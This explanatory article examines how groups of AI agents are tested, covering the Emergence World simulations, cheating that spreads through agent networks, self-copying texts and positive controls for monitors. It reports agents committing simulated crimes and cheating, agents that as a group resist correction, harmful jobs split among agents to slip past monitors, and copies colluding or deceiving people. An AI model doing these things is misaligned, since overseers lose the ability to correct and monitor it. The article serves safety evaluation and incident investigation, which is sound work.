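Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* makes a fair case for long simulations, arguing that short benchmarks miss coalitions and changes in behaviour that take weeks to develop. But the company, which Barkley describes as helping small businesses build applications with AI, has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the results.

Accounts of the first edition, in May, show how easily such results become distorted. Fortune (2026) reported 683 crimes in 15 days in the world run by Gemini 3 Flash, the most of any model. Yet the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) credits Gemini with maintaining order. GPT-5-mini's world had two crimes but lasted only seven days. In *Emergence World*, the newsletter by aigovernancelead adds that each world had just ten agents and designed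 incentives, and that no independent party had yet audited the experiment.

### What a quiet trial shows

Suppose an operator runs all these tests and nothing spreads or accelerates. How reassuring this is depends first on the number of separate groups. If none of n groups has an outbreak, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true outbreak rate is

1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

None of the 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks cheated on the second problem. But agents in the same network influence one another, so the sample is better counted as 12 networks than as 3,055 agents. With no cheating in 12 networks, the upper limit on the rate is 22 per cent. The formula also assumes that future groups resemble the tested ones. That assumption can fail badly, since cheating reached 30 per cent on the first problem with the same model and layout.

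A larger group can behave differently even if each agent stays the same. If each post has four times as many readers, for example, an R of 0.5 becomes 2. A trial may also be too small to show sustained growth. In a team of six, a habit that starts with one agent can double only about two and a half times before every agent has it.

Incentives can change the result just as much. Tasks that no model had ever solved dominated discussion on OpenAI's board. A trial with only solvable tasks might have produced little contact between agents, and staff could have concluded that the model preferred to work alone. New training can also change how a model treats other agents, so a quiet trial of one version doesn't show how the next will behave.

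A failure to find something that spreads may also reflect a weak search. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search to create self-copying texts for four test actions. For one action, the main search found nothing that worked, but a different search method succeeded. They also failed to make text alone spread in a simulated social network. This is evidence that such spread is difficult, but a better search might still succeed.

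A finding that no habit is spreading is more informative if operators also run a positive control, in which they instruct some agents to pass on a marked word and check whether the monitors detect its spread. If the monitors miss the word, their failure to detect other habits is little evidence that none are spreading. Operators should repeat even a trial that passes this check when they change the model, enlarge the group or reward different behaviour.

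### What evaluators and funders say is missing

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that large groups of agents can suddenly develop new behaviour and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions". In June the company and its partners offered up to $10 million for research in four areas. Realistic test environments would make the experiments above easier to run and repeat. Research on agent networks could help explain when groups gain abilities or become unstable. Identity and reputation systems could help establish which agent did what. Research on oversight would cover monitoring agents in use and limiting the harm they cause together. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce awards in the autumn.

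Anderson found that the safety reports companies publish with new models contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions he named were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. He also cites research showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group, and that monitors reading one agent at a time can miss a harmful job divided among several. Testing whether one agent obeys a stop command therefore doesn't show whether the whole group would stop. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests.

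On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations after incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether copies colluded or deceived people. They would then ask whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address that cause. METR has since announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, for work that includes investigating incidents and tracking recursive self-improvement. On 30 September, it published written testimony to the US Senate by its president, Chris Painter, on how to anticipate such incidents.

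One of METR's questions is whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. Answering it requires new experiments on the same model, so a company that permanently shuts a model down needs to keep a secure copy for investigators.
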